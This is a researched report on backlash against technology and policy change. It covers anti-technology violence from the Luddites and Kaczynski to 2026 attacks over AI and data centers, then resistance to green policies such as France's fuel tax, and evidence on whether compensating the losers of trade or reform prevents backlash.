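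In France, workers around Rouen destroyed hundreds of spinning machines in 1789, when the state was too weak to stop them. The historian Jeff Horn argues that fear of similar attacks discouraged French manufacturers from mechanizing for decades. But Britain also had cheaper coal and higher wages, which made machines more profitable, so its government's decision to suppress machine breaking can't fully explain why it mechanized faster. The Swing riots don't fit Frey's argument well, since the government punished the rioters harshly and the machines still disappeared for a time. His argument works best when owners badly want to keep their machines. In that respect AI companies, which have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, resemble the mill owners much more than the farmers.

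### From Kaczynski to the Berlin power cut

Neighbors who knew who the Luddites were rarely told the authorities. Most people who have attacked technology since the 1970s have acted alone or in small cells, with few supporters and no employer to bargain with.

The best known is Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who left his post at Berkeley in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He targeted people he associated with modern technology, including a computer scientist and a geneticist. Kaczynski believed that industrial society would destroy human freedom and could not be reformed, so he wanted it to collapse. An employer could have satisfied the Nottinghamshire knitters with higher pay, but no company or government could have given Kaczynski what he wanted. In 1995 two newspapers published his essay after he offered to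 stop killing if they did. His brother recognized the ideas and style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the next year. He died in prison in 2023.

Kaczynski's readers have come from very different political movements. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) traces the attacks that followed. In Mexico, a network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild claimed the killing of a scientist in 2011. It went on to claim 48 attacks, mostly in Latin America, before its activity declined. These eco-extremists see technology as an enemy of wild nature. Italian anarchists, who see it as a tool of the state, shot and wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company in 2012. Far-right extremists have attacked mobile phone masts in several countries. On April 3, 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. He had run an Instagram account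 with more than 200,000 followers.

In Germany, an anarchist network called Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, according to Lubrano. One of them stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin for several days in 2024, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. In January 2026 the group claimed an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It described the attack as resistance to fossil fuels and to the data centers that AI requires. The outage mostly affected ordinary Berliners, some of whom had no heating in freezing weather, and there is no sign that it slowed any work on AI.

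The anarchists' targets have changed as AI has grown. In November 2025 a cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center at Meudon, near Paris, and accused its owner, Equinix, of helping to build surveillance tools and weapons. Lubrano thinks scattered cells and individuals are choosing similar targets without one organization directing them.

### Attacks on robotaxis

Driverless cars are probably the easiest AI systems for a passerby to attack, because they drive on public streets with nobody at the wheel. People have attacked them for very different reasons, and it is hard to tell the motive from the damage alone.

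Police in Chandler, Arizona, where Google's sister company Waymo was testing its vans, recorded at least 21 attacks on them in the two years to late 2018. People slashed tires and threw rocks, and one man pointed a gun at a van with a human safety driver inside. Several of the attackers were plainly angry about the technology. A self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in neighboring Tempe in March 2018. One man who repeatedly harassed the vans with his car complained that Waymo was using his neighborhood for experiments. In San Francisco in 2023, activists used traffic cones to immobilize driverless cars without damaging them. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes this as an established form of protest and treats opposition to self-driving cars as largely symbolic.

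Other cases have less to do with AI. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo car, smashed its windows and set it on fire. Nobody made a political demand. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people burned several Waymo cars downtown. Some protesters distrusted the cars because police had used footage from their cameras. But rioters have long burned ordinary cars too, so counting every burned robotaxi as an attack on AI would greatly exaggerate the hostility to it. Waymo suspended its service near the Los Angeles protests but kept expanding to other cities.

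### The attacks of April 2026

In April 2026, two attacks in one week targeted people instead of machines. On April 6, somebody fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a member of the city-county council, while he and his young son were inside. Gibson had recently supported a data center in his district, and he found a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". The police called it an isolated, targeted attack. CBS News reported that they had no suspect the next day, and no arrest appears to have followed. In June, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) could still cite only the note as immediate evidence of a motive.

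On April 10 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and then went to the company's headquarters, where security guards confronted him. No one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, and allege that he traveled to California to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California prosecutors added a charge of attempted murder.

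The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI and appeared to list the names of other AI executives. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been an accomplice.

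Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told reporters in July that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense wasn't seeking that option, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. If the lawyer is right about the psychosis, the case is weaker evidence of public anger at AI than the headlines suggested, though illness and a political motive can coexist.

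Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a gun toward Altman's property. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, a charge that doesn't imply a political motive. That week, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* concluded that there was no clear trend of AI-related violence yet.

### Threats to local officials

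Since April, most reported intimidation has targeted officials in small towns and counties. Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned in May because of death threats over a data center that OpenAI and Oracle are building there, the Miami Herald reports. A commissioner in Box Elder County, Utah, who had approved a data center said in August that police were stationed outside his house.

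Officials who side with the opponents get threats too. On August 3 the council of Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Less than two weeks later police warned members of a credible death threat connected with a data center project, and nobody knows whether the sender supported or opposed the project. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* also describes Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people where Google was considering a site. The council there postponed a vote on a moratorium after threatening posts on Facebook, then rejected it 3 to 2 a week later with police in the building.

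Some of the cited cases have only a weak connection to AI. In June the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists concern about data centers' water use among the plotters' motives. Abrams describes the evidence more narrowly. According to one affidavit, a suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose many complaints included data centers.

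### Poor counts and small numbers

Nobody knows how much anti-technology violence there is. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, writes that no comprehensive global database exists and that existing databases often put such attacks in other categories. They frequently list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributed 36% of the terrorist attacks it recorded for 2025, including failed plots, to left-wing and anarchist extremists, but that category mixes attacks on technology with attacks on banks, police and political parties. Researchers therefore can't say with confidence whether anti-technology violence is rising, although Lubrano believes it is.

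The best American figures cover threats and come from the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University. It knew of at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centers in the year to April 2026. For 2025, it recorded 550 cases against local officials across all issues. The two periods overlap only partly, but AI apparently accounted for about 1% of cases. The number of AI-related cases has very likely risen since then, judging by those in Michigan, Iowa and Utah. Part of the increase may come from more reporting, because the press began looking for such stories after the April attacks.

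The Soufan Center followed discussion of data centers on social media, mainly X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the posts opposing data centers. Most of the direct threats of violence targeted buildings and equipment, and fewer targeted officials or companies. Many came with jokes or memes and named no specific place or person. The few that matter are hard to pick out. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends looking for signs of preparation, such as a specific target, rather than hostility to AI.

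### Why attackers choose particular targets

Lubrano sorts the grievances behind anti-technology violence into three kinds. Material grievances concern money and living conditions, such as lost jobs, low pay or a higher electric bill. Ontological grievances concern what it means to be human, and include the feeling that machines are taking away people's skills, purpose or freedom. Existential grievances concern the survival of humanity or the natural world. The Luddites' grievances were mainly material and Kaczynski's mainly ontological, while the writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama are about extinction. Lubrano thinks AI provokes unusually strong feelings because it causes all three kinds of grievance at once. For example, an illustrator who loses her job to AI may also lose her sense of who she is and believe that the next generation of AI could kill her children.

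The kind of grievance affects what could calm people down. Pay and compensation can, at least in principle, address a material grievance, but they would not reassure someone who expects AI to cause human extinction.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, has proposed how such grievances lead to particular targets. According to the Soufan Center's summary of his argument, AI spreads decisions across so many people and systems that a person it harms often can't tell who is responsible, a problem he calls the accountability gap. When software rejects a claim for benefits, for instance, the programmers have never heard of the claimant, the agency relies on the software, and the clerk can't overrule it. Veilleux-Lepage argues that the anger then shifts to people and buildings that stand for the system, such as a well-known executive or a data center. As executives hire more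 guards, attackers may turn to easier targets, including local officials who have no protection and whose addresses are public.

Some evidence supports this argument. People seem to look for someone to blame when a machine is at fault, as in the layoff experiment where automation led participants to dismiss more immigrants. Threats against local officials, who were also predicted to become targets, have continued since the argument appeared.

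But the recent cases can be explained without an accountability gap. Gibson had publicly supported the data center, and if the note is sincere, whoever shot at his house was punishing him for that support. Altman runs one of the companies building the technology that his alleged attacker feared. The Luddites also attacked visible machines, and they knew which employers had cut their pay. A clearer example of the gap would be someone who lost a benefit or a job because of an algorithm and attacked a target that had no part in the decision, but none of the well-documented American cases fits that description. Veilleux-Lepage presents his argument as a theory for others to test, and concedes that hundreds of millions of people have similar grievances while only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. At most, the accountability gap could explain how the few violent people choose their targets,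 not why they become violent.

### Concessions, discredit and repression

Research on other causes suggests that violence by small groups rarely gets them what they want. In a 2006 study, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which were trying to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier. About a quarter of the violent campaigns succeeded, compared with just over half of the nonviolent ones. Violent campaigns may have faced harsher governments, so the difference probably overstates the advantage of peaceful methods.

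The data center cases look similar so far. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that Gibson said after the shooting that he still supported the project. Salix voted against the moratorium. Zink left her job, but construction in Saline Township continued. Opponents have stopped or delayed many data centers through hearings, lawsuits and votes, but there is no comparable record of threats doing so.

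The Swing riots show that violence can sometimes work, but thousands of laborers took part in them, and a property owner in 1831 could reasonably infer that many more were ready to join. One man with a firebomb is much weaker evidence that others would do the same. In Granovetter's terms, he may have a threshold of zero, meaning that he would act even if no one else did. Praise from other people is more worrying because it suggests to the next attacker that others would join him. After a reporter for Heatmap posted about the Gibson shooting, one user wrote in a popular reply that they would vote to acquit the gunman. The Soufan Center also found messages supporting the attack on Altman, though far fewer than after the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024.

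Violence can also hurt peaceful opponents. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in 2020 that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s increased support for the movement's aims, whereas violent ones pushed some white voters toward the Republicans in the 1968 election. But in experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues found that when one part of a movement used more radical tactics, people became more sympathetic to its moderates, who seemed reasonable by comparison. That works only if people can tell the two apart, and a movement's opponents have an incentive to blur the difference. Two days after the attack on Altman, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan blamed people who warn of AI catastrophe for helping to incite it. (The later section on catastrophic risk discusses how such accusations affect AI safety advocates.) Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood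 group fighting the data center that Gibson supported, condemned the shooting immediately, Mirror Indy (2026) reported.

The authorities had begun to watch lawful opponents more closely before April. A police intelligence center in Philadelphia warned in a bulletin that data centers in the region could face physical or cyber attacks, though it had no specific information about any plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the bulletin cited criticism of data centers on a local anti-capitalist blog. Abrams argues that this kind of monitoring could make critics more hostile by convincing them that the government sees them as enemies. She recommends that police concentrate on signs of violent intent and that politicians respond to the complaints themselves. It is too early to know whether the monitoring has had this effect, but it is far milder than what the Luddites faced, and opponents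 of data centers have kept winning votes despite it.

Threats may do more harm to the meetings where residents can object lawfully. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that police have arrested residents at public meetings about data centers. Some councils have stopped taking public comment, according to Tom's Hardware. A town that stops listening to its residents because of a few threats becomes more like the partly closed cities where Eisinger found the most protest.

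## The yellow vests and resistance to green policies

In November 2018, drivers across France blocked roads over a fuel tax increase, even though parliament had passed it a year earlier and was phasing it in yearly. People who lose their jobs to a machine rarely get that much warning. The revolt suggests that announcing a change early and introducing it slowly may not be enough to prevent a backlash.

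### From a fuel tax to a revolt

France began taxing carbon in fossil fuels in 2014, at €7 per ton of carbon dioxide. The tax had reached €44.6 by 2018 and was due to reach €86.2 by 2022, according to *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020). By the paper's figures, the remaining increase would have added about 9 cents to a liter of gasoline over four years. But the price of diesel had already risen by about a fifth in a year, mostly because crude oil had become more expensive. The government was also using most of the tax's growing revenue for its general budget. In January 2018 it had abolished the wealth tax on everything except real estate, so many drivers concluded that they were paying for a tax cut for the rich.

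Priscillia Ludosky, who sold cosmetics online from a suburb of Paris, had started a petition for lower fuel prices in May. It took off in October, around the time a truck driver called on Facebook for a national blockade. On November 17 more than 280,000 people took part, wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. Sympathizers who stayed away could show their support by putting a vest on the dashboard. Such signals matter in Kuran's account of revolutions because they let people see how many others agree.

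*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) attributes the start of the protests mainly to car-dependent workers in rural and semi-urban areas. About two-thirds of households in Paris have no car, but a nursing assistant in a small town may drive 30 kilometers to work because there is no bus. The government had also lowered the speed limit on most country roads in July 2018. The economist Pierre Boyer and colleagues later linked local protests to long commutes and the new limit.

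Within weeks the protesters were also demanding a higher minimum wage, the return of the wealth tax, and referendums that citizens could call, including to remove officials. Their complaint had widened from the fuel tax to who gets to decide on taxes. Most were not hostile to environmental policy. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which yellow vest activists worried about the environment and supported various green measures, but wanted fairer ones.

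The movement had no leaders the government could negotiate with, and some of its Saturday marches turned into riots. In early December the government canceled the increase planned for January, which would have raised about €4 billion in 2019. President Emmanuel Macron then offered roughly €10 billion in help, including €100 a month more for minimum-wage workers and a tax cut for many pensioners. He did not restore the wealth tax or grant the referendums, but he held a national debate and later asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate measures. The government and parliament weakened or dropped many of their proposals.

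The yellow vests returned in the fall of 2026. *Calls for new 'gilets jaunes' protests in October on social media* (Lilley, 2026) reported the first calls in September, as fuel prices rose. *More than 1,300 protests planned across France this Saturday* (Topalidou, 2026) reported that organizers planned more than 1,300 actions for October 17, with high school students joining in. For the movement's eighth anniversary in November, *Huit ans après, les Gilets jaunes visent un week-end européen* (24matins, 2026) counted only 44 demonstrations announced in France, though the two figures may not be comparable. Announcements don't reliably predict turnout, but the concessions of 2018 evidently did not resolve the grievance.

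### Why a dividend did not persuade people

Many economists thought governments could solve this problem by dividing the revenue from a carbon tax equally among all adults. Most people should then gain, because the rich buy more fuel than the poor and so pay more of the tax. In February and March 2019, Douenne and Fabre described such a policy to 3,002 French people. It would increase the tax by €50 a ton, raising the price of gasoline by 11 cents a liter and the price of gas heating by 13%, and pay each adult €110 a year.

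Suppose a couple burns 900 liters of gasoline a year and heats with electricity, which the tax does not cover. They would pay €99 and receive €220, a gain of €121. A second couple with the same income burns 1,800 liters and spends €1,000 a year on gas heating. They would pay €328 and lose €108 unless they used less fuel. Douenne points out that such differences between households with similar incomes raise doubts about fairness even when the policy helps the poor on average.

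Douenne and Fabre estimated from official household surveys that 70% of households would gain. Only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, and another 22% expected no effect. 10% approved of the policy, and 70% disapproved. Adjusted for household size, the average gain would have been €24 a year, but respondents expected to lose €89.

The researchers then used each person's car, mileage and heating to estimate whether their household would gain or lose, and told a large part of the sample the result, adding that such estimates were right five times out of six. Of those who had expected to lose but learned that they would probably gain, only 12% changed their minds. In the much smaller group who had expected to gain but learned that they would probably lose, 82% changed their minds. The pattern was similar among people whose gain or loss was so large that the estimate was almost certainly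 right. Telling people that the policy favored the poor did not convince them either.

To test whether expecting to lose money reduced support for the tax, Douenne and Fabre offered versions of the dividend with different income limits, so that chance decided whether some people qualified. Believing that they would not lose money made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. Respondents also doubted that the policy would do much for the climate. They had some reason to, since Douenne and Fabre calculated that it would cut French emissions by only 0.8%.

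One explanation is distrust. Drivers see the tax every time they fill the tank, but they have to trust the government to send the check every year, and the French government had kept most of the revenue for the previous several years. Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people accept facts that suit what they already think. Opponents of the tax and supporters of the yellow vests were the least likely to accept good news about it. Douenne and Fabre can't fully separate the two explanations, and they ran their survey during the revolt. In polls taken before and after the movement, about half of the French accepted a higher carbon tax, according to Douenne and Fabre's later summary. There they recommend an information campaign as the first step, which is an odd choice because the information in their own survey convinced few people.

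From 2019 Canada's federal government taxed fuel in provinces without a carbon price of their own and returned about 90% of the money to households as a dividend. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was getting 1,120 Canadian dollars a year. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that many Canadians did not know about the payments or underestimated them, and that telling people the true amount did not increase support. The government undermined its case in 2023 by exempting heating oil, which is most common in the Atlantic provinces. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax", and despite the payments, Prime Minister Mark Carney ended it for consumers in April 2025, shortly before that month's election.

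### Milan's ban on older cars

In July 2018 Milan's center-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced that the city would ban older, more polluting cars on weekdays from an area where 97% of residents live. Colantone and colleagues surveyed 1,073 car owners there in 2021. They focused on diesel cars that met the Euro 4 emission standard, which the city planned to ban from October 2019. The median owner of such a car reported losing €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income.

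Diesel owners might vote differently from gasoline owners regardless of the ban, and so might owners of older cars. To allow for this, Colantone and colleagues measured the voting gap between diesel and gasoline owners among those with Euro 4 cars, then subtracted the corresponding gap among those with newer Euro 5 cars, which the ban did not cover at the time. The difference should be the effect of the ban, which made affected owners 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the Lega, a right-wing populist party that opposed the ban, in the European election of May 2019. About 24% of the whole sample voted for the party. These owners had shown no unusual shift toward the Lega in earlier elections.

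The election came five months before the ban applied to these cars, so their owners were voting on an expected loss. Few of them abandoned the mayor's Democratic Party. About half of those who switched to the Lega had previously voted for small parties. The owners had not turned against environmentalism either. If anything, they were slightly more interested than other drivers in donating to a local clean-air group, but they were much more likely to say that governments and big companies should bear the responsibility.

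Owners who received money from the city toward a replacement were no more likely to vote for the Lega than drivers whom the ban did not affect. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Owners had to apply, and those who did may have trusted the city more to begin with. Some also got the money only after the election, because the first round of payments was open only to people with low incomes. (The next section asks how well compensation works in general.)

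### Spain's agreement with its miners

Spain's Socialist government gained votes in mining towns after agreeing to close their mines, even though closing a coal mine hurts a town far more than banning a car hurts its owner. In October 2018, after six weeks of talks with unions and mining companies, the government agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019 and to spend €250 million over the following years. About 1,700 workers would lose their jobs. Those over 48 or with 25 years of service could retire early. Younger miners got retraining and €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and their towns got money for new businesses and land cleanup.

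In the election that followed in April 2019, the Socialist vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in 108 mining municipalities than in 416 others in the same three provinces, according to Bolet and colleagues. For comparison, they cite a study in which Spanish governing parties lost 1.6 points in towns where a company had moved jobs abroad.

Payments to individual miners do not seem to explain the gain, since it was no larger where miners made up more of the population. The gain was larger in Asturias, where more miners belonged to unions. The unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and people there trusted them more than they would have trusted a minister. French drivers had no such organization to check the government's promises for them. But Asturias differs from the other two provinces in other ways too, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

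The circumstances were also unusually favorable. The mines depended on subsidies that the European Union had ordered Spain to end, so the unions were negotiating the terms of a closure that was probably coming anyway. With so few miners, the government could afford about €150,000 for each lost job. People voted before most of the money was spent, so the result reflects their trust in the agreement rather than their satisfaction with what it delivered. The closures helped Spain move away from coal, whose share of electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

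### Wind turbines, boilers and livestock

A policy can lose a party votes even when most people support it. Bolet and colleagues describe a study by Leah Stokes of wind power in Ontario, which a large majority of residents supported. The governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote in precincts with a proposed or working turbine, and then weakened its policy. Supporters of wind power were spread across the province and had other issues to vote on, while people living near the turbines still had them in mind when they voted.

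A draft law leaked in Germany in early 2023 would have required almost every new heating system to run on at least 65% renewable energy from January 2024. In many homes this would have meant a heat pump costing tens of thousands of euros, and the draft became public before the government had settled the subsidies. Parliament passed a weaker version in September, with later deadlines for existing buildings. The far-right Alternative for Germany rose from about 15% to over 20% in polls that year, although immigration and inflation also helped it. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to abolish the law.

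Dutch farmers rebelled against plans to cut nitrogen pollution, which comes largely from livestock. In 2022 the government published a map with targets for cuts of up to 95% in some areas, and ministers talked of buying out farms by force if necessary. In March 2023 the Farmer–Citizen Movement, a party founded in 2019, came first in all twelve provinces. Farmers are too few to produce such a result, so most of the party's voters must have had other reasons, such as feeling that The Hague ignored the countryside. The party joined the national government in 2024 but won only four of 150 seats in 2025.

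### Which policies survived

Policies with visible costs met the most resistance. Drivers see fuel prices posted at filling stations, and a family that needs a new boiler gets one large bill. Canada dropped its consumer carbon tax but kept charging large industrial emitters for carbon, a cost most voters never notice paying. Douenne and Fabre found that the French preferred standards and subsidies to taxes, perhaps because the costs of taxes are easier to see. Standards can have visible costs too, as Germany's heating law did.

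People also cared about how the burden was shared. BSI Economics reports a survey in which two-thirds of the French were willing to eat less red meat and use almost no fossil fuel if everyone made an equal effort. Saying so in a survey is easier than doing it, but the answer fits the yellow vests' anger about the wealth tax. A tax on driving also feels like a punishment to someone who can't get to work any other way, and Douenne and Fabre found that a lack of alternatives such as public transportation was a major obstacle to changing habits.

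Spain negotiated with the people affected before it set the terms, whereas France consulted its citizens after the riots. This may be the most useful difference between them, because negotiating early addresses the distrust that made the dividend fail. But Spain also hid the cost from most voters, paid generously and had few losers, so nobody can tell from one case how much the negotiations contributed.

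Milan's ban survived even though it imposed a highly visible cost on vehicle owners and gave them little say. It initially covered about 118,000 of the city's 684,000 vehicles, and Sala easily won reelection in 2021. A government can apparently survive an unpopular policy if it hurts few enough people, even if those people move to a populist party.

AI could leave far more people worse off than Milan's ban did, and unlike Hollywood's screenwriters, few of them have had a say in the terms. Some of the harms are also easy to see, such as a layoff or a higher electric bill near a data center. If a government promised everyone a yearly share of AI profits as compensation, the French survey suggests many people would not believe it, and Canada's experience suggests some would not notice the money when it came.

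## Whether compensating losers prevents backlash

Most research on whether compensation prevents backlash has looked at trade, where governments have promised to look after the losers since the 1940s. Outside trade, Spanish miners accepted a settlement for their lost jobs, but most French people did not believe that a carbon dividend would leave them better off.

### The bargain behind open trade

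In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie argued that Western governments had struck a bargain with their citizens after the Second World War. They opened their markets to foreign goods but used unemployment insurance, pensions and controls on the movement of money to protect people from the worst effects. He called this embedded liberalism. Abdelal and Ruggie, in *The Principles of Embedded Liberalism*, contrast it with the open world economy of 1870 to 1914, when governments offered much less protection. European governments tried to restore that system in the 1920s, but by then workers had gained political power and the attempt failed. Abdelal and Ruggie conclude that open markets last only while the public regards them as legitimate.

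*Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (Rodrik, 1998) found that countries that trade more have bigger governments, whether they are rich or poor. Rodrik suggests that public spending works as insurance. A country that depends on copper exports loses much of its income when the copper price falls, but its teachers and nurses still get paid. Once he accounted for such risks, including volatile prices and reliance on a few exports, trade by itself no longer predicted a bigger government. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) argues that these risks lead to bigger government only in democracies, where voters can get the protection they want. These findings fit Ruggie's bargain, but they don't show that trade would have provoked a backlash without the spending.

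### Why people reject a change that would help most of them

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that sensible voters can reject a reform even when most of them would gain from it. Suppose 100 people vote on opening their country to imports. Forty work in export industries and know they will gain. The other 60 work in protected industries, where 20 will move to better jobs and 40 will end up worse off, but nobody knows which group they will be in. If every gain and every loss is $1,000, each of the 60 expects

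(20 × $1,000 − 40 × $1,000) ÷ 60 = −$333.

All 60 vote no, although 60 of the 100 would have gained. The result holds even if voters don't fear risk and know the overall numbers.

Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a reform that hurts most of them, but they can repeal it once they see how they have fared. After a rejection, nobody learns how they would have fared, so the same 60 people vote no again. This may be why authoritarian governments were the ones that opened the economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Business owners there opposed the reforms at first and later became their strongest defenders.

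Compensation could change the vote without covering the losses in full, but only if voters believe it will last. Suppose each of the 60 winners has to pay $600 into a fund for the losers. The $36,000 total gives each of the 40 losers $900. A winner now gains $400 and a loser loses $100, so each uncertain voter has an expected gain of about $67 and should vote yes. But after the reform the winners know who they are, and with 60 votes out of 100 they can abolish the fund. Voters who foresee this will reject the reform. Acemoglu's rich elite had the same trouble making promises that people would believe.

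Unlike the change in this example, which happens only if people vote for it, AI spreads unless somebody stops it. People who expect to lose from AI therefore have to organize against it, which is much harder than voting no.

### Bismarck's insurance and the socialist vote

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, created the first national system of social insurance partly to weaken the socialist movement. The socialists' share of the vote had risen from 3.2% in 1871 to 9.1% in 1877. In 1878, the government banned socialist organizations after blaming socialists, without clear evidence, for two attempts on the emperor's life. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting, 2025) reports that the authorities shut down more than 200 associations and 400 publications within a year, though socialists could still run for parliament as individuals. Bismarck then introduced health insurance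 in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889.

The socialist vote fell to about 6% in 1881, then recovered to nearly 10% in 1884. In 1890 it reached almost 20%, more than any other party received. Bismarck lost office that year, and the ban expired.

Kersting tested whether the health insurance had contributed to this growth. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had coverage through their employers or miners' guilds, so the law changed little for them. He compared 229 Prussian constituencies by how many people the law newly covered, allowing for the number of blue-collar workers in each. The socialists gained more where the law newly insured more workers. An increase of one standard deviation in new coverage added about 1.6 percentage points to the socialist vote share between 1881 and 1884, a period in which the party gained about two points on average.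 The parties allied with Bismarck tended to lose votes.

The insurance didn't start until after the 1884 election, so voters can't have been reacting to how well it worked. Kersting thinks they gave the socialists credit for it because the party had long stood for workers' interests. Bismarck later told parliament that even this modest progress would not have happened without widespread fear of the socialists, and the party quoted him in its campaigns.

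Kersting found no sign that banning socialist organizations reduced the socialist vote either, and the party did slightly better in places where the government had banned a local organization. He cites another study, though, in which expelling socialist leaders from cities did reduce the party's vote. Because he compares constituencies with one another, he can't say how the socialists would have done nationally if Bismarck had never offered insurance.

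The insurance may still have made the socialists less revolutionary. Their members of parliament became more willing to bargain, and the party helped run insurance funds. According to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held posts in the insurance system, the labor courts and similar bodies by 1914. In Easton's terms, Bismarck failed to win specific support for his government but may have strengthened diffuse support for the German state. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on votes, since growing parties often become more moderate anyway.

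### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States tried to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports. President John F. Kennedy needed labor unions to accept lower tariffs, so his 1962 trade law created Trade Adjustment Assistance. Combined with unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training. But workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026).

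Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the payments, and officials approved under 15% of claims in the next two years, down from 81% in 1980. Unions had once asked for the program, but by then they were calling it "burial insurance".

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, was far too small for the surge in Chinese imports. Leibenluft cites an estimate that the surge eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Congress opened it to service workers in 2009 but let it lapse in 2022, so it now serves only people who had already been approved.

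For decades, most evaluations found that the program did little for participants. The best-known evaluation, published by the research firm Mathematica in 2012, estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, largely because people earned so little while they trained. But it followed them for only four years, during a severe recession, and those who joined may have had worse prospects than those who didn't.

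*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, by the economist Benjamin Hyman, avoids the last problem by comparing similar workers whose applications went to lenient or strict investigators. The Labor Department assigned applications more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more than others. Workers who got into the program gave up about $10,000 in income while training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the gains faded with time in states where training was short. The program therefore failed mainly by leaving out most of the people it was meant for.

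### Whether aid changes votes

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) found that voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, they punished him less where officials had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc found that counties with a record of successful applications to the program made fewer requests for protection from imports. They also found that successful applications helped Democrats running for reelection. Bismarck's allies had gained nothing from their insurance, but Democrats had fought for the program for decades, so voters may have found it easier to credit them. *How Responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (Kim and Pelc 2021) reports that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas where the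 program had responded less to job losses. Leibenluft describes a similar effect in another study as modest.

Counties that got more aid may already have differed politically from other counties. *Trade Competition and Worker Compensation* argues that applications depend largely on what local legislators think of the program. Balcazar and Lee (2025) largely avoid this problem because they use the near-random assignment of applications to faster and slower officials. Delays caused by slow officials changed votes and attitudes in the affected communities. Balcazar and Lee argue that late payments make people doubt that the government can protect them, which weakens their support for open trade.

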